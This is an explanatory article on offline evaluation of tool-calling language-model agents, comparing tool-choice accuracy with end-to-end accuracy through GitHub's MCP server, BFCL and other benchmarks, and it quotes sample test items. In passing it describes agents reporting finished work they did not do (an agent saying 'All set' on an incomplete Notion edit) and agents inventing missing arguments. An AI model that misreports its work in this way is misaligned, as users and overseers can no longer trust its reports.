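# Tool-choice accuracy and end-to-end tool-use accuracy as offline measures of language-model agents

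## How an agent calls a tool, and where each test stops

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by letting a language model request actions from other software, such as looking up a record, searching a code repository or sending a message. Each available action is a tool, a function outside the model with a name, a description and typed inputs. A tool call is the model's structured request to run one named tool with stated arguments. Some companies say "function calling" or "tool use" instead of "tool calling", and *Tool calling* (Rijo, 2026) treats the terms as synonyms.

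Developers measure tool use in two ways. Tool-choice accuracy is the share of test requests on which the model names the tool recorded as correct (the gold label), regardless of what arguments it supplies or whether anything runs. End-to-end accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent achieves the required result after the tools run and the model uses their output. Measuring tool-choice accuracy takes only a file of requests, a list of tools and one model response per request. Measuring end-to-end accuracy takes working tools or a good imitation of them, plus some way to check the result. Whether tool-choice accuracy can stand in for end-to-end accuracy depends on what happens between naming a tool and finishing a task, which is easiest to see by following a single request from start to finish.

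GitHub, the code-hosting company, publishes a set of tools for agents. Its *Measuring what matters* describes how its engineers check those tools. One test item is a question about how many issues people created in the repository github/github-mcp-server during April 2025. An issue is an entry in a project's list of bugs, requests and tasks. The gold label is a call to the tool `list_issues` with three arguments: the owner `github`, the repository `github-mcp-server`, and a `since` date of midnight on 1 April 2025.

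### MCP and MCP servers

GitHub offers its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that software uses to make tools available to language models. Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connector for each service in every application. Anthropic published the standard in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later added support. In December 2025, as Rijo recounts, Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, citing more than 10,000 active public servers. By July 2026, the project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

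A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program or hosted service that lists tools and runs them. It answers a `tools/list` message with the name, description and input format of each tool, and it runs a tool when it receives a `tools/call` message. Because the messages are separate, a tester can fetch the list once, store it, and show it to a model repeatedly without sending a call. The stored list can go out of date, though. The MCP specification lets a server change its list over time and vary it with the caller's permissions, and the server that GitHub (2026) documents shows five groups of tools by default and others only if the user switches them on.

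### One request from start to finish

The application first puts the tool list into the model's input as text. The model relies almost entirely on the tool descriptions, so a small edit to one can change results a lot, as GitHub's engineers have found. A server can also send general instructions, such as to use one tool before another or to fetch long results in pages. GitHub (2025) added such instructions to its own server.

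Then the model decides whether it needs a tool at all. It needs one for the April count, because the figure is in GitHub's database, but not to explain what an issue is. Model providers offer a setting that lets developers allow, require or forbid a tool call. If a tester requires a call, the test doesn't measure whether the model can make this decision itself.

If the model needs a tool, it picks one. For the April question, GitHub's server has two plausible tools. `list_issues` returns the issues of one repository, with optional filters for labels, state and date, while `search_issues` takes a query in GitHub's search syntax. GitHub reports that models used to confuse the two often.

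The model then writes the arguments. `list_issues` requires only an owner and a repository, so the model has to infer that "during April 2025" calls for an optional date filter and write the date in the right format. Some providers can force the arguments to fit the tool's declared format, which prevents malformed dates, but the model can still enter the wrong date.

So far the model has only written the call, because it cannot run tools itself. The application now checks the call and passes it to the server, perhaps after showing it to the user, since the MCP specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse. The server validates the arguments, queries GitHub and replies. If there is an error, such as a date out of range, the server returns a message that the application should pass to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. The model can therefore sometimes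 complete the task despite a mistake in the arguments, but a test that compares one call with a gold label does not allow a retry.

Finally, the model reads the reply and either calls a tool again or answers. Most of the difficulty in the April example is in this step, because the gold-label call returns more than the issues created in April. GitHub defines the filter behind `since` as selecting issues "updated at or after the given date", and the server's source code passes the `since` value straight to that filter. The reply should therefore cover every issue from April 2025, older issues that changed after 1 April, and all issues opened from May onwards. The total that comes with the reply counts all of these issues.

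To get the right number, the model has to ignore that total, check each issue's creation date, and keep fetching pages until it has every issue created in April. *Migrate list_issues tool from REST to GraphQL API* (MattBabbage, 2025), the code change that added the `since` filter, includes a sample reply with a total of 622 and more pages to come. The server returns at most 100 issues a page, so reading a list that long takes seven calls, or fewer if the model sorts by creation date and stops early. A model that makes the gold-label call but reports the total as April's count is almost certainly wrong, even though it chose the right tool and arguments.

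Judging by the documentation, `search_issues` seems to need fewer steps. GitHub's *Searching issues and pull requests* describes a `created` filter that accepts date ranges, so one query could return only April's issues. The gold label, `list_issues`, is also reasonable, since awesome-copilot, a shared collection of guides for GitHub's coding assistant, recommends it for simple filters within a single repository. But a model that chose `search_issues` might well find the task easier, and a test of tool names would mark it wrong.

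### Where each test stops

The table lists the points where testers usually stop this sequence and what a test ending at each point would establish about the April question.

| Kind of test | Where it stops | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | After the model picks a tool | Whether the model named `list_issues` |
| Argument matching | After the model fills in the arguments | Whether owner, repository and date match the gold label |
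| Execution on a mock server | After the answer, with stand-in replies | Whether the model can get April's count out of a prepared reply |
| Execution on a live server | After the answer, with real replies | Whether the answer matches the repository's true count |
| Deployment test | After real users have received the answer | Whether the working product serves people who ask such things |

GitHub's pipeline covers the first two rows. It sends each stored request and the tool list to several models, records the tools and arguments they return, and scores them. It checks arguments only when the model chose the right tool, so the argument score excludes every request where the model didn't.

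A mock server shows the same tool list as the real one but returns scripted, recorded or generated results, or none at all. How far a test can go depends on what the mock returns. If it returns nothing, the test in effect ends at the arguments. If it replays a recorded page of issues, the tester can see whether the model reads creation dates or just copies the total. But if the mock has only a recorded reply for `list_issues`, it has no recording to replay when the model calls `search_issues` instead.

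A live server is a real one whose data, availability and behaviour the tester does not fully control. A server can be live even when it runs on the tester's own machine. GitHub publishes a version of its server that anyone can run locally, but it still needs a GitHub access token and reads and writes GitHub's real data. The April example also shows how live data changes. The correct count for April 2025 should hardly change now, unless someone deletes or transfers an issue, but the reply to the gold-label call grows with every new issue, so the same question takes more pages and more care to answer each month.

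### Offline does not mean unexecuted

An offline test works from stored requests, away from real users. Tools may still run during the test, although people often use "offline" as if it meant that no tool runs. Whether or not tools run, the test can cover one step or a whole task.

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, ran a test that was offline and end-to-end at once. They built a fictional company inside Odoo, a business-management system that anyone can host, and sealed it in containers. They then gave an agent jobs such as filling two customers' orders for chairs within a budget and a deadline, and afterwards compared the database with a description of the state that a correct solution would leave behind. No real customer was involved, yet every command ran. (Their agent wrote its own scripts where GitHub's picks from a menu, but the method of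 checking would suit either.)

Running without error doesn't show that the agent succeeded, either. In one of their tasks, the policy was to order only from American vendors. The agent's script ignored the country field and looked for words such as "American" in the vendors' names. The code was valid but applied the wrong filter, much like filtering for "updated since April" when the request was for "created in April".

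Tests can also combine execution and task coverage in other ways. A tester can execute a single `list_issues` call and compare the returned data with a stored result, without running a whole task. The tester can also test a step from the middle of a task without running any tools, by giving the model the first page of issues as if the model had already fetched it and scoring only whether it requests the next page. Measurements in deployment can be narrow too. A company could log which tool its product names on real traffic and have staff label a sample. The company would learn about real requests, but no more about finished tasks than it would from a test on stored requests. A figure such as "92% offline accuracy" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the tools ran and how much of the task the test covered.

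### A short history of the tests

Research on tool use came shortly before the products. Rijo dates ReAct to October 2022 and Toolformer to February 2023. In ReAct, models alternated reasoning with actions such as searching Wikipedia, while Toolformer was a model trained to decide for itself when to call a calculator or search engine. OpenAI released function calling to developers in June 2023. Much of the early testing focused on the call itself. Gorilla, a 2023 project from Berkeley, parsed a model's call and compared its structure with a reference. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes API-Bank, also from 2023, as a fairly simple test of planning, finding and calling 73 tools. ToolBench and its more stable successor, StableToolBench, extended this kind of test to thousands of real services. The Berkeley Function-Calling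 Leaderboard introduced an ongoing public comparison of models based on whether the names and arguments in their calls were correct.

Later tests covered behavior that a single call cannot show. In τ-bench, an agent for a business such as an airline has to find out what a simulated customer wants, consult the company's rules and then change records in a mock database. The Berkeley leaderboard added tasks that run over several turns. Albayaydh and colleagues note that models did markedly worse on these than on picking a function in a single turn, though those models are now old and the gap may be different today. In 2025, test builders began taking tools from MCP servers. Some tests run these tools, while others only show the model a list of them. GitHub's pipeline only shows the list and handles one call per request. Its engineers say they need to execute the tools, or mock them faithfully,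 before they can test longer sequences.

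## Tool-choice accuracy: definition, calculation and what it can show

A tester can treat tool choice as a classification problem in which each stored request is an item to classify, each tool on the list is a class, and the gold label is the right class. If the model names the gold-label tool on C of N requests, its tool-choice accuracy is C/N. Naming another tool, inventing a tool that isn't on the list and returning no readable call all count as errors.

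Tool-choice accuracy is simple to calculate, but its meaning depends on who wrote the requests, which tools the model could choose from and how the tester handled requests with no single right tool.

### GitHub's calculation

Each entry in GitHub's test file contains a request in ordinary language, the expected tool and the expected arguments. Besides the April question, the published entries include requests to merge a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), to ask two named people to review another, and to summarize the comments in a discussion. GitHub tests every pairing of model and server because models differ in how they use the same tools.

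The engineers also compute figures for each tool, because a single accuracy figure for the whole file doesn't show which tools the model mixes up. A tool's precision is the share of the model's calls to it that were correct. Its recall is the share of requests labelled with that tool for which the model called it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), and it is low if either is low.

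GitHub illustrates this with an invented case of 20 requests, ten for `list_issues` and ten for `search_issues`. The model gets every `list_issues` request right, but it also calls `list_issues` on three of the `search_issues` requests. A confusion matrix sets the expected tools against the called ones:

| Expected tool | Model called `search_issues` | Model called `list_issues` |
|---|---|---|
| `search_issues` | 7 | 3 |
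| `list_issues` | 0 | 10 |

Accuracy is 17 out of 20, or 85%. The model called `list_issues` 13 times and was right ten times, so precision for that tool is 10/13, or 0.77, while recall is 1. For `search_issues`, precision is 1, because the model never called it by mistake, and recall is 7/10, or 0.70. The F1 scores are 0.87 for `list_issues` and 0.82 for `search_issues`. In all three errors, the model called `list_issues` when `search_issues` was correct, so an engineer would start with the sentences in the descriptions meant to distinguish the two tools. Three errors spread across unrelated tools would also give 85% accuracy but would need different fixes.

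Accuracy and precision also depend on the mix of requests. If the same model, with the same habits, faced 90 requests for `list_issues` and 10 for `search_issues`, its accuracy would be 97%. If those numbers were reversed, accuracy would drop to 73%, and precision for `list_issues` would fall to 10/37, or 0.27. Recall for each tool would be the same in both cases. A test file with ten requests per tool doesn't represent any particular team's traffic, but a team that knows how often its users need each tool can weight the recalls by those shares to estimate accuracy on its own traffic.

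### How much 20 requests can tell

With only 20 requests, 85% is a rough figure. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Shahriar and Mastoi use in *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a test of small models. For an observed share p on n requests, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.85 and n = 20, the centre is 0.794 and the half-width 0.154, so the interval runs from about 64% to 95%. A model that picks the right tool two times in three could produce this result, and so could one that is right 94% of the time. The recall of 0.70 for `search_issues` rests on just ten requests, and its interval runs from about 40% to 89%. If the model had got 170 out of 200 right, the interval for accuracy would narrow to between 79% and 89%.

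The formula also assumes that the requests are independent random draws from the population the tester cares about. When engineers write the requests by hand, with several following the same pattern, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula's estimate. GitHub's engineers call the number of examples the weak point of offline evaluation and don't consider results from a couple of examples per tool reliable on their own.

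### Scoring the arguments

When the model chooses the right tool, GitHub computes four measures of the arguments. The table shows these measures for the April question, whose gold label is a call to `list_issues` with an owner, a repository and a `since` date.

| Measure | What it checks | A call that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Argument hallucination | Whether the model used argument names that the tool doesn't define | One that adds `created_month` |
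| All expected arguments provided | Whether every argument in the gold label is there | One with only an owner and a repository |
| All required arguments provided | Whether every argument that the tool insists on is there | One without an owner |
| Exact value match | Whether the values are identical to the gold label's | One with 2 April as the date |

The scoring could miss an argument that is valid but unwanted. For example, a call that also filtered for closed issues would invent no argument names and leave nothing out. Whether it failed on values would depend on how the pipeline treats a value with no expected counterpart. Shahriar and Mastoi's scoring had a similar gap, and they report success both with and without a penalty for extra arguments.

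When argument accuracy is computed only on requests where the model chose the right tool, it can rise without any call getting better. Suppose the model picks the right tool on 17 of 20 requests and fills in the arguments correctly on 15 of those 17. Argument accuracy is 88%, and the whole call is right on 15 of 20 requests, or 75%. After someone edits a tool description, the model starts to pick the wrong tool on the two requests whose arguments it used to get wrong. Argument accuracy rises to 100%, tool-choice accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, and the share of fully correct calls stays at 75%. That share equals tool-choice accuracy times argument accuracy, provided that a call's arguments count as correct only when all of them are right.

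Some checks on a call need no gold label. In *RGFC*, Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) test in order whether the named tool is on the list, whether the argument names fit that tool, and whether the request supports the values. They gave six small models up to 15 attempts at each request, and the only feedback after a failure was the same "wrong" signal each time. The share of calls that passed all three checks rose from 44% to 59%, but F1 against the gold calls rose only from 0.51 to 0.54. A call can name a listed tool, with valid argument names and values supported by the request, and still be the wrong call.

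Forcing a model to write valid calls has a similarly limited effect. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied this constraint to Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls rose by 15.5 percentage points and the share of correct calls by only 5.5. Two other models already wrote valid calls every time, and the constraint didn't change their accuracy.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard matches calls

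The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) compares the structure of calls because comparing their text would reject many correct ones. A program parses the model's call into a function name, argument names and values, then checks each part against a reference. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) call this method Abstract Syntax Tree evaluation in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. It can scale to thousands of functions because none of them has to run.

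Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the benchmark for another testing framework, includes a typical item. The user has a die that comes up six 60% of the time and wants the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model is given one function, `calc_binomial_probability`, which takes a whole number of trials `n`, a whole number of successes `k` and a probability `p`. The gold call has n = 20, k = 5 and p = 0.6. (The item belongs to a group whose functions can also be run, but it still illustrates the matching.) A structural matcher accepts the same call with `p` written first, but rejects it if `p` is 60 or if `n` is the text "20" instead of a number.

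*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) describes BFCL's matcher as tolerant of argument order and formatting but strict about data types. The order of elements within a list does matter, according to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), and if a request needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole test item. Because the rules are fixed, the same output always gets the same score. *Notation Matters* (2026) rates BFCL the most reproducible of its four benchmarks for this reason.

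Fixed rules can be too strict, though. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing which model should handle a tool call, gives the example of a user who wants the sales tax on purchases in three cities. The agent can make the three calls in any order and can write "Illinois" or "IL", and a fair test has to accept all of these. *CONFETTI* (2025) keeps the tree comparison but scores text values by how close their meanings are. *PluginEval* (2026) has a language model judge whether the arguments mean the same as those in a human-checked gold call, and forbids the judge to add requirements. Both methods accept more correct answers than strict matching, but they bring in a second model that can be wrong. The gold labels can also be wrong, which is why *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares BFCL's verdicts with human ones.

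BFCL also scores the whole call, so its scores can differ a lot from tool-choice accuracy. In results from August 2025 in *Reasoning through Exploration*, GPT-5 scored 76% on BFCL's curated "Multiple" tasks, which offer several functions, while Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters scored 92%. The smaller model was probably not better at choosing tools. GPT-5 scored 59% on the "Simple" tasks, which offer only one function, so most of its errors there must have come from the arguments, the format or a failure to call at all, rather than from confusion between tools. OpenAI's o3 scored 88.5% on "Multiple" and 0% on tasks that need several calls at once. The zero suggests a problem with how the model or the test setup handled multiple calls, and is little evidence about the model's choice of tools.

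### The tool list is part of the test

Picking the right tool is easier from a short list. In the BFCL tasks that *Brief Is Better* (2026) uses, the model is given two to four functions, so random guessing would be right 25% to 50% of the time, but it would rarely be right on GitHub's full list of tools.

Products with hundreds of tools often don't show the model all of them. A search step picks a shortlist, and the right tool may not be on it. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, score such shortlists with a correction for chance:

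bits over random = log₂(observed success / random success)

Observed success is the share of requests for which the shortlist contains the right tool. If the shortlist holds K of N tools and only one tool is right, random success is K/N. A score of zero means that the search step does no better than chance, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of observed to random success. Once observed success stops rising, doubling the length of the shortlist lowers the score by one bit.

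To test how shortlists affect the model's choice, the team pooled 370 functions from BFCL's "Simple" tasks and ranked them for each request by keyword match. For each of 120 test requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to pick exactly one tool from the top of the ranking. In the middle row of the table, a small trained program decided how many tools to show for each request.

| Tools shown | Right tool shown | Right tool chosen, if shown | Right tool shown and chosen |
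|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

A model that must choose from a list of one tool scores 100% regardless of its ability. The right tool was missing from the list on 35% of the requests. A tester can reveal this problem by applying the same correction for chance to the model's own choice. Choosing correctly from a list of one then scores log₂(1/1), or zero bits, while choosing correctly 87.1% of the time from a list of five scores log₂(0.871/0.2), or 2.1 bits out of a possible 2.3.

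Repantis and colleagues intended the correction for the shortlist, where it rewards selectivity. A shortlist of one tool, which is right 65.0% of the time, beats chance by a factor of 240, or 7.9 bits. A shortlist of five scores 6.0 bits, but it led to more right choices overall. A product team might well prefer a longer shortlist that leaves out the right tool less often.

The rows in the table's third column are also hard to compare, because each covers a different set of requests. Longer shortlists add requests on which the keyword ranking did worse, and the model errs more often on those. On the 78 requests where the right tool ranked first, so that every shortlist contained it, the model chose correctly 96.2% of the time with the adaptive list and 94.9% with five tools, a difference of about one request. Shorter lists may still help on harder requests, but the six-point gap in the table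 overstates the benefit.

Repantis and colleagues calculate the last column, labelled "end-to-end", by multiplying the share shown by the share chosen. Their study does not cover arguments or run any tools, so the figure is the tool-choice accuracy of the search step and the model together.

A long tool list can also overwhelm a model. Garimella and colleagues took BFCL requests and padded the tool list with randomly chosen functions. With up to 50 tools, 63% of calls passed the study's three checks, but with 100 or more only 9% did. The models were small enough to run on a personal computer, and larger ones may do much better. The first check establishes only that the named tool is on the list, so these percentages are not tool-choice accuracies. Difficulty also depends on how similar the tools are. Five near-synonyms are harder to tell apart than five unrelated tools, but a correction for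 chance treats both lists alike. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), Afsar found that 68.8% of BFCL's raw rows exactly repeat another tool's name and description, so its stock of tools is less varied than its size suggests.

### Requests without one right tool

C/N assumes each request has exactly one right tool. Often there are two, as with `list_issues` and `search_issues` on the April question. In a set of 367,174 MCP tools, Li, Qiao and Gao found 169 records named `send_email`, with 78 different parameter sets among them. Their *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) examines how models choose when every candidate is right. They gave five recent models everyday requests, such as sending an email or opening an issue, and offered two, three or five tools that differed in one respect: the server name, the tool name, the description or the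 parameters. They rotated the tools so that each appeared in each position equally often, and estimated the effect of position separately.

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the parameters mattered most, with larger and more consistent effects than the descriptions. When one of two email tools named its address field `recipient_id` and the other named it `to`, the models chose the `recipient_id` tool 1% to 10% of the time. When that field was named `receiver` instead of `recipient_id`, they chose the tool 35% to 51% of the time. Models also chose tools with separate fields for a repository's owner and name more often than tools with a single combined field. If the tools differed only in their names, the models often chose the first one listed. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), by contrast, treats the quality of the description as the main factor when models choose between equivalent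 tools.

None of these choices was a mistake, yet a test with one gold label per request would mark about half of them wrong if the tester picked the labels at random. A model that always takes the first tool could score 100% or 0%, depending on how the tester ordered the list. A tester can fix this by accepting every tool that works and shuffling the list between runs. The BFCL pool that Repantis and colleagues built may have this problem, because it contains functions named `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`, and only one of them counts as right for a given request. Models do respond to real differences between tools, though. When a request included a CC recipient and only one tool had a field for it, all five models in the study by Li and colleagues chose that tool, even when it came second.

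Other requests need no tool. To score them, a tester has to add "no tool" as a class, as *From Docs to Descriptions* does in its formal definition of selection. Otherwise a model isn't penalized for calling a tool on every request. The entries that GitHub has published all require a tool, so they can show when a model fails to call one, but not when it calls one needlessly. BFCL includes requests for which none of the listed functions is relevant, as *Notation Matters* notes. These can separate models that otherwise look similar. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, accuracy at withholding a call ranged from 46.0% to 91.5%, a wider spread than the same models showed in matching calls.

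Whether a request needs a tool can also depend on the model. A strong model can multiply two three-digit numbers reliably, while a weak one should use a calculator. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled each question separately for each model. They ran each question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. Then they offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it. Across four models with three to eight billion parameters, the decision to call the tool didn't match the label on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

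The errors went in both directions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator without needing it on 38.2% of all the arithmetic problems. The three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 mostly made the opposite error. It needed the calculator on 2,085 of the 4,000 problems but didn't call it on 1,559 of those, or about 75%. Skipping a necessary call is the worse error because it risks a wrong answer, while an unnecessary call to a calculator only takes a little time. Counting a tool as necessary after one failure in ten is also a strict criterion, because it includes questions that a model usually gets right. Still, when models could plausibly answer a question unaided, a fixed "needs a tool" label will be wrong for some of them.

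Some requests leave out information the tool needs. If a user types "Merge PR 123" and the conversation doesn't identify the repository, a good agent asks which one. But if the gold label is `merge_pull_request`, that agent scores zero for tool choice, while an agent that invents a repository gets full marks. Adding a "no tool" class helps only partly, because a useful question and an unhelpful refusal are both text without a call, and someone has to read the text to tell them apart. BFCL has tasks with a missing function or parameter, but these are in its multi-turn conversations. Test builders can also drop such requests, as Garimella and colleagues did with ambiguous ones, but this makes the test easier than real use as well as making the labels cleaner.

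### Requests that contain the answer

Test prompts can also contain the correct answer. Shahriar and Mastoi tested whether models with fewer than two billion parameters could make tool calls on small, cheap computers. They wrote 100 prompts, 20 for each of five mock tools. Each prompt named the tool and gave every argument and its value, so the model only had to put this information into JSON, a standard format for structured data. Shahriar and Mastoi acknowledge that this measures how well a model follows instructions and copies text more than how well it recognizes what a user wants.

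The results support this. The best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, succeeded on 79% of the prompts, and it named the right tool in 82 of the 83 replies from which the scoring program could recover valid JSON. Across all models and settings, 588 of the 658 failures happened because the program could not recover any JSON, and only 27 because the tool name was wrong. In one setting, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 100% on email but 0% on weather because of formatting. Such failures matter to anyone who wants to run one of these models on a cheap board, since a model that can't copy a call won't manage a harder test, but a high score wouldn't have shown that the model could choose a tool.

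Most tests reveal less of the answer than this, but many reveal some of it in the wording of the request. GitHub's request to merge a pull request, for example, contains nearly every word of the tool name `merge_pull_request`. Running a program with no understanding of language on the same requests is one way to measure the effect. In the study by Repantis and colleagues, keyword ranking put the right BFCL function first, out of 370, on 65.0% of the test requests. On MetaTool, whose tool descriptions share fewer words with its requests, keyword ranking put the right tool first only 33% of the time. A model's score of 80% is therefore stronger evidence of ability beyond keyword matching on a test like MetaTool than on one where keyword matching alone achieves most of that score.

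### Catching regressions and isolating the choice

Within these limits, tool-choice accuracy is very useful for catching regressions, meaning changes that make a product worse. The test costs little to run and needs no cleanup, because testing a tool such as `merge_pull_request` doesn't actually run it. A team can run the whole file every time someone edits a description or adds a tool, then use the confusion matrix to see which pairs of tools have become harder to tell apart.

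For this purpose the team should compare results on the same requests before and after the edit and look at the requests that changed between right and wrong. An exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if changes in either direction were equally likely. If three requests go from right to wrong and none go the other way, that probability is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so chance could easily explain the split. If all the changes go the same way, it takes six to get below 5%. Shahriar and Mastoi used this test to compare two ways of generating text with the same model. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 50 prompts succeeded only with the first method and 10 only with the second, a split that chance would very rarely produce. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the counts were 15 and 19, which is no evidence of a difference. An engineer doesn't always need a statistically significant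 result, though, since reading three requests that broke after an edit may be enough to find the cause.

The measure also isolates one step, which makes it useful for research into why models choose the wrong tool. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) examined attention in three open models. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. Chen gave each model 300 BFCL requests and, instead of letting it write a call, took the tool name to which it assigned the highest probability. This produced 198 wrong choices out of 900. In 80% of them, the model had given more attention to the correct tool's description than to any other, compared with 21% expected by chance, so the models usually weren't overlooking the right tool.

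Chen then tried to correct the wrong choices. Moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed 18.2% of them, and repeating its description fixed 16.7%. Artificially increasing the model's attention to the correct description fixed 90.9%, and made only 2.7% of the previously correct choices wrong. This suggests that the models had the information but lost it late in the process, when making the choice. This method helps diagnose the errors but isn't a practical fix, because it requires knowing the correct tool in advance. A version without that requirement still raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9%. In a full task, attributing a failure to this step would be much harder, because arguments, tool replies and later calls would also affect the result.

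These results depend heavily on how Chen elicited the choices. When the same models wrote their calls freely, they named the right tool 92.9% of the time instead of 78.0%, so many of the 198 failures probably wouldn't occur in normal use. Wrong arguments were a bigger problem than wrong tools. Writing freely, the three models got the whole call right on 28%, 67% and 77% of requests. When Chen forced them to start with the correct tool name, they got only 24%, 44% and 55% right, apparently because the forced opening disrupted their usual format. Offering the improved choice as a one-line hint in the prompt avoided that disruption but raised the share of fully correct calls by only 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

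## End-to-end accuracy: what counts as success and how reliably it is judged

End-to-end accuracy is the fraction of tasks that the agent completes successfully. Counting the successes is difficult because a program usually has to judge hundreds or thousands of runs. It can inspect the records or files the agent leaves behind, look for facts in the answer, compare the agent's calls with a reference trajectory, or ask a language model whether the run succeeded. All four methods pass some runs that failed and fail some that succeeded.

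### Four ways to decide success

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks the final state. In one example, an agent has to edit a résumé in Notion, a service for shared documents. It must replace an outdated project with a new one, add a divider, a heading and a paragraph after the projects, and add a section with at least three skills. The agent finishes with "All set" and a summary of its work, but a script then reads the page, finds only one new skill and nothing after the projects, and fails the run.

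A state check accepts any route to the right result, but it doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, and it can't score a task that changes nothing. The question about April's issues on GitHub is such a task, because GitHub's records stay the same whether the agent reports the right count or a wrong one.

State checks wrongly reject a run when the expected state is more exact than the task requires, for example when it specifies the punctuation of a note. They can also do so when a task has two reasonable outcomes and the tester recorded only one. Preventing such errors takes a lot of work. Each of MCPMark's 127 tasks took three to five hours of expert time, and the average checking script is about 210 lines long. The experts also altered the final state by hand to confirm that each script could distinguish success from failure.

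When a task asks a question, testers can instead check the facts in the answer. MCP-Atlas, for example, has a language model compare the answer with a list of expected claims. This method would catch the wrong count for April, but it would pass an agent that guessed the right number or that closed an issue by mistake while finding it. Checking the answer with a plain text search adds further errors. If the right count were 62, a search for "62" would accept "622" and reject "sixty-two".

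Matching a reference trajectory is closest to a test of tool choice. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an agent that must add a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. A test could require four calls in order: look up the booking, look up the customer, change the booking and update the support ticket. An agent that read the ticket first, skipped the customer lookup or repeated a call after a brief error would fail the test even if it did the job. The method can also pass an agent that gets the task wrong, such as one that makes the reference call for the April question but reports the wrong count. Comparing calls makes more sense when the rules require or forbid a step, such as getting a manager's approval before a refund.

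Some tasks have neither a fixed final state nor one right answer. In one task from *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a user wants to know why a common type of melanoma becomes resistant to treatment, and asks for recent papers, open clinical trials and reports of side effects. Programmed rules check whether the agent's tools exist, whether the arguments fit their declared formats and whether the calls run. A language model then scores how well the agent completed the task, chose its tools and planned. Such a judge can accept many good answers, but it can also give credit for work that the agent confidently reports but never did, or mark an answer down for lacking something the user didn't ask for. *MCP-Bench* shuffles the judge's prompts and averages its scores, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove mistakes the judge makes every time.

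### How often the verdicts are wrong

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, an audit from mid-2026, checked by hand how often such verdicts are wrong, using 496 tasks from four benchmark families. Three expert annotators reviewed the requests, calls, tool replies, changes of state and final answers, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The review took 89 hours, or about 10.8 minutes per task. If all three read every run, that is less than four minutes per task for each annotator. The annotators' verdict differed from the official one on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

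| Benchmark | How it decides success | Agent's model | Tasks | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database state and statements in the answer | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model checks claims in the answer | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Structure of calls and state of a simulator | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model judges the run | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

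The samples are large enough to distinguish the best row from the worst, but not to rank rows with similar results. The 95% Wilson interval is 6% to 17% for τ²-Bench Retail, 8% to 22% for MCP-Atlas and 22% to 40% for LiveMCPBench.

τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, failed an agent for a correct answer because the task's gold label was wrong. The user asked the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. It also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the expected state. However, the gold label required the answer to contain the text "1628", a total that included the flights the user wanted to cancel. The audit lists this task under retail, although it concerns flights.

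In another task, the user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool, and the benchmark passed it. The expected final database was identical to the starting one, and no other check required a return, so an agent that changed nothing would pass. The audit doesn't explain why the expected database was unchanged. If the shop's rules prohibited both returns, leaving the records alone would have been right, and the agent's only fault would have been how it dealt with the customer.

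Of the 11 disagreements on τ²-Bench, eight were successes that the benchmark marked as failures and three were failures that it marked as successes. These errors partly cancel in the average, so the official score was only 4.5 percentage points (five tasks in 112) below the annotators' score, although 9.8% of the verdicts were wrong. An overall score can therefore be roughly right even when the verdicts on single tasks are too unreliable for studying why an agent failed.

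Strict state checks also caused problems in BFCL. The auditors examined 50 multi-turn conversations, 25 of which had officially failed. In 20 of those failures, the stated reason was that the simulator's final state didn't match the expected one. Some of those agents had skipped a required action. Others reached a final state that differed only in punctuation or in details irrelevant to the task, and the test stopped others before they could correct an earlier step.

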